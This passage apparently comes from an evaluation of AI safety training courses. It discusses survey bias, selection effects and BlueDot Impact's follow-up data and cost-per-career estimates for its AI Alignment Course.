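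These answers are useful for comparing parts of the course. The same respondents rated the exercises 5.7 and their facilitators 8.4, so general unhappiness is unlikely to explain the low score. The answers are much less useful for judging the programme as a whole, because people who dropped out or lost interest were probably less likely to fill in the form. If the 85 non-respondents had not changed their career plans at all, the average rise across the intake would have been about 5 percentage points rather than 10.5. The organisers warned that the responses might not be representative.

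They asked for both career estimates at the end of the programme because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. That was sensible, but it relied on people remembering how they had felt months earlier. Someone who has just spent seven weeks on a course may underestimate how interested they were at the start.

An even bigger difficulty is that the programme attracted people who were already considering this career. If two students decide to work on AI safety, only one takes the course, and both have jobs in the field three years later, a survey of former participants will count the one who took it as a success, although the other got there without it. One of the organisers later acknowledged that people take such courses because they are already interested, so nobody can know which of their later steps were due to the course. Choosing among equally good applicants by lottery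 would give a much better estimate of the course's effect, as long as someone followed up those who missed out.

### Later evaluations

*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) followed people for longer. In 2022, BlueDot Impact offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants. It later looked up all 342 and sent them a survey in January 2024. It judged that 18 had been working on AI safety when it accepted them and that 123 were now doing so more or less full time, a rise from 5% to 36% (BlueDot Impact gives the second figure as 37%).

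BlueDot Impact found that 85 of the 105 additional people had already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and argued that the course had helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot Impact believed that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course, although it credited the course with all 20 in its conclusion.

This estimate is more careful than a simple count of alumni because it separates the two sets of people, but it still depends on BlueDot Impact's own judgement of what people would otherwise have done. ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and made AI risk much more familiar, and BlueDot Impact notes that there were far more opportunities in the field by 2024, so some people with no plans in early 2022 would surely have changed direction anyway.

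At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20 careers. If the course was responsible for only half of them, the cost per career rises to about £15,000.

BlueDot Impact's review of the June 2024 course looks at attendance and project work. It does not estimate the course's effect on careers, which Jones calls very difficult to measure, partly because graduates often need more training before they can contribute much. By the eighth session, 67% of participants were still attending, compared with 71% in the March course. Half completed a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in early 2023.

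Jones suspects that keeping people in the same group and giving them templates and regular check-ins helped them stay through the project phase. All of these results come from online courses, but a weekly group in Cambridge could also provide the benefits that participants most often attributed to the discussions: a better understanding of the readings, contact with other people and a reason to keep up with the work.
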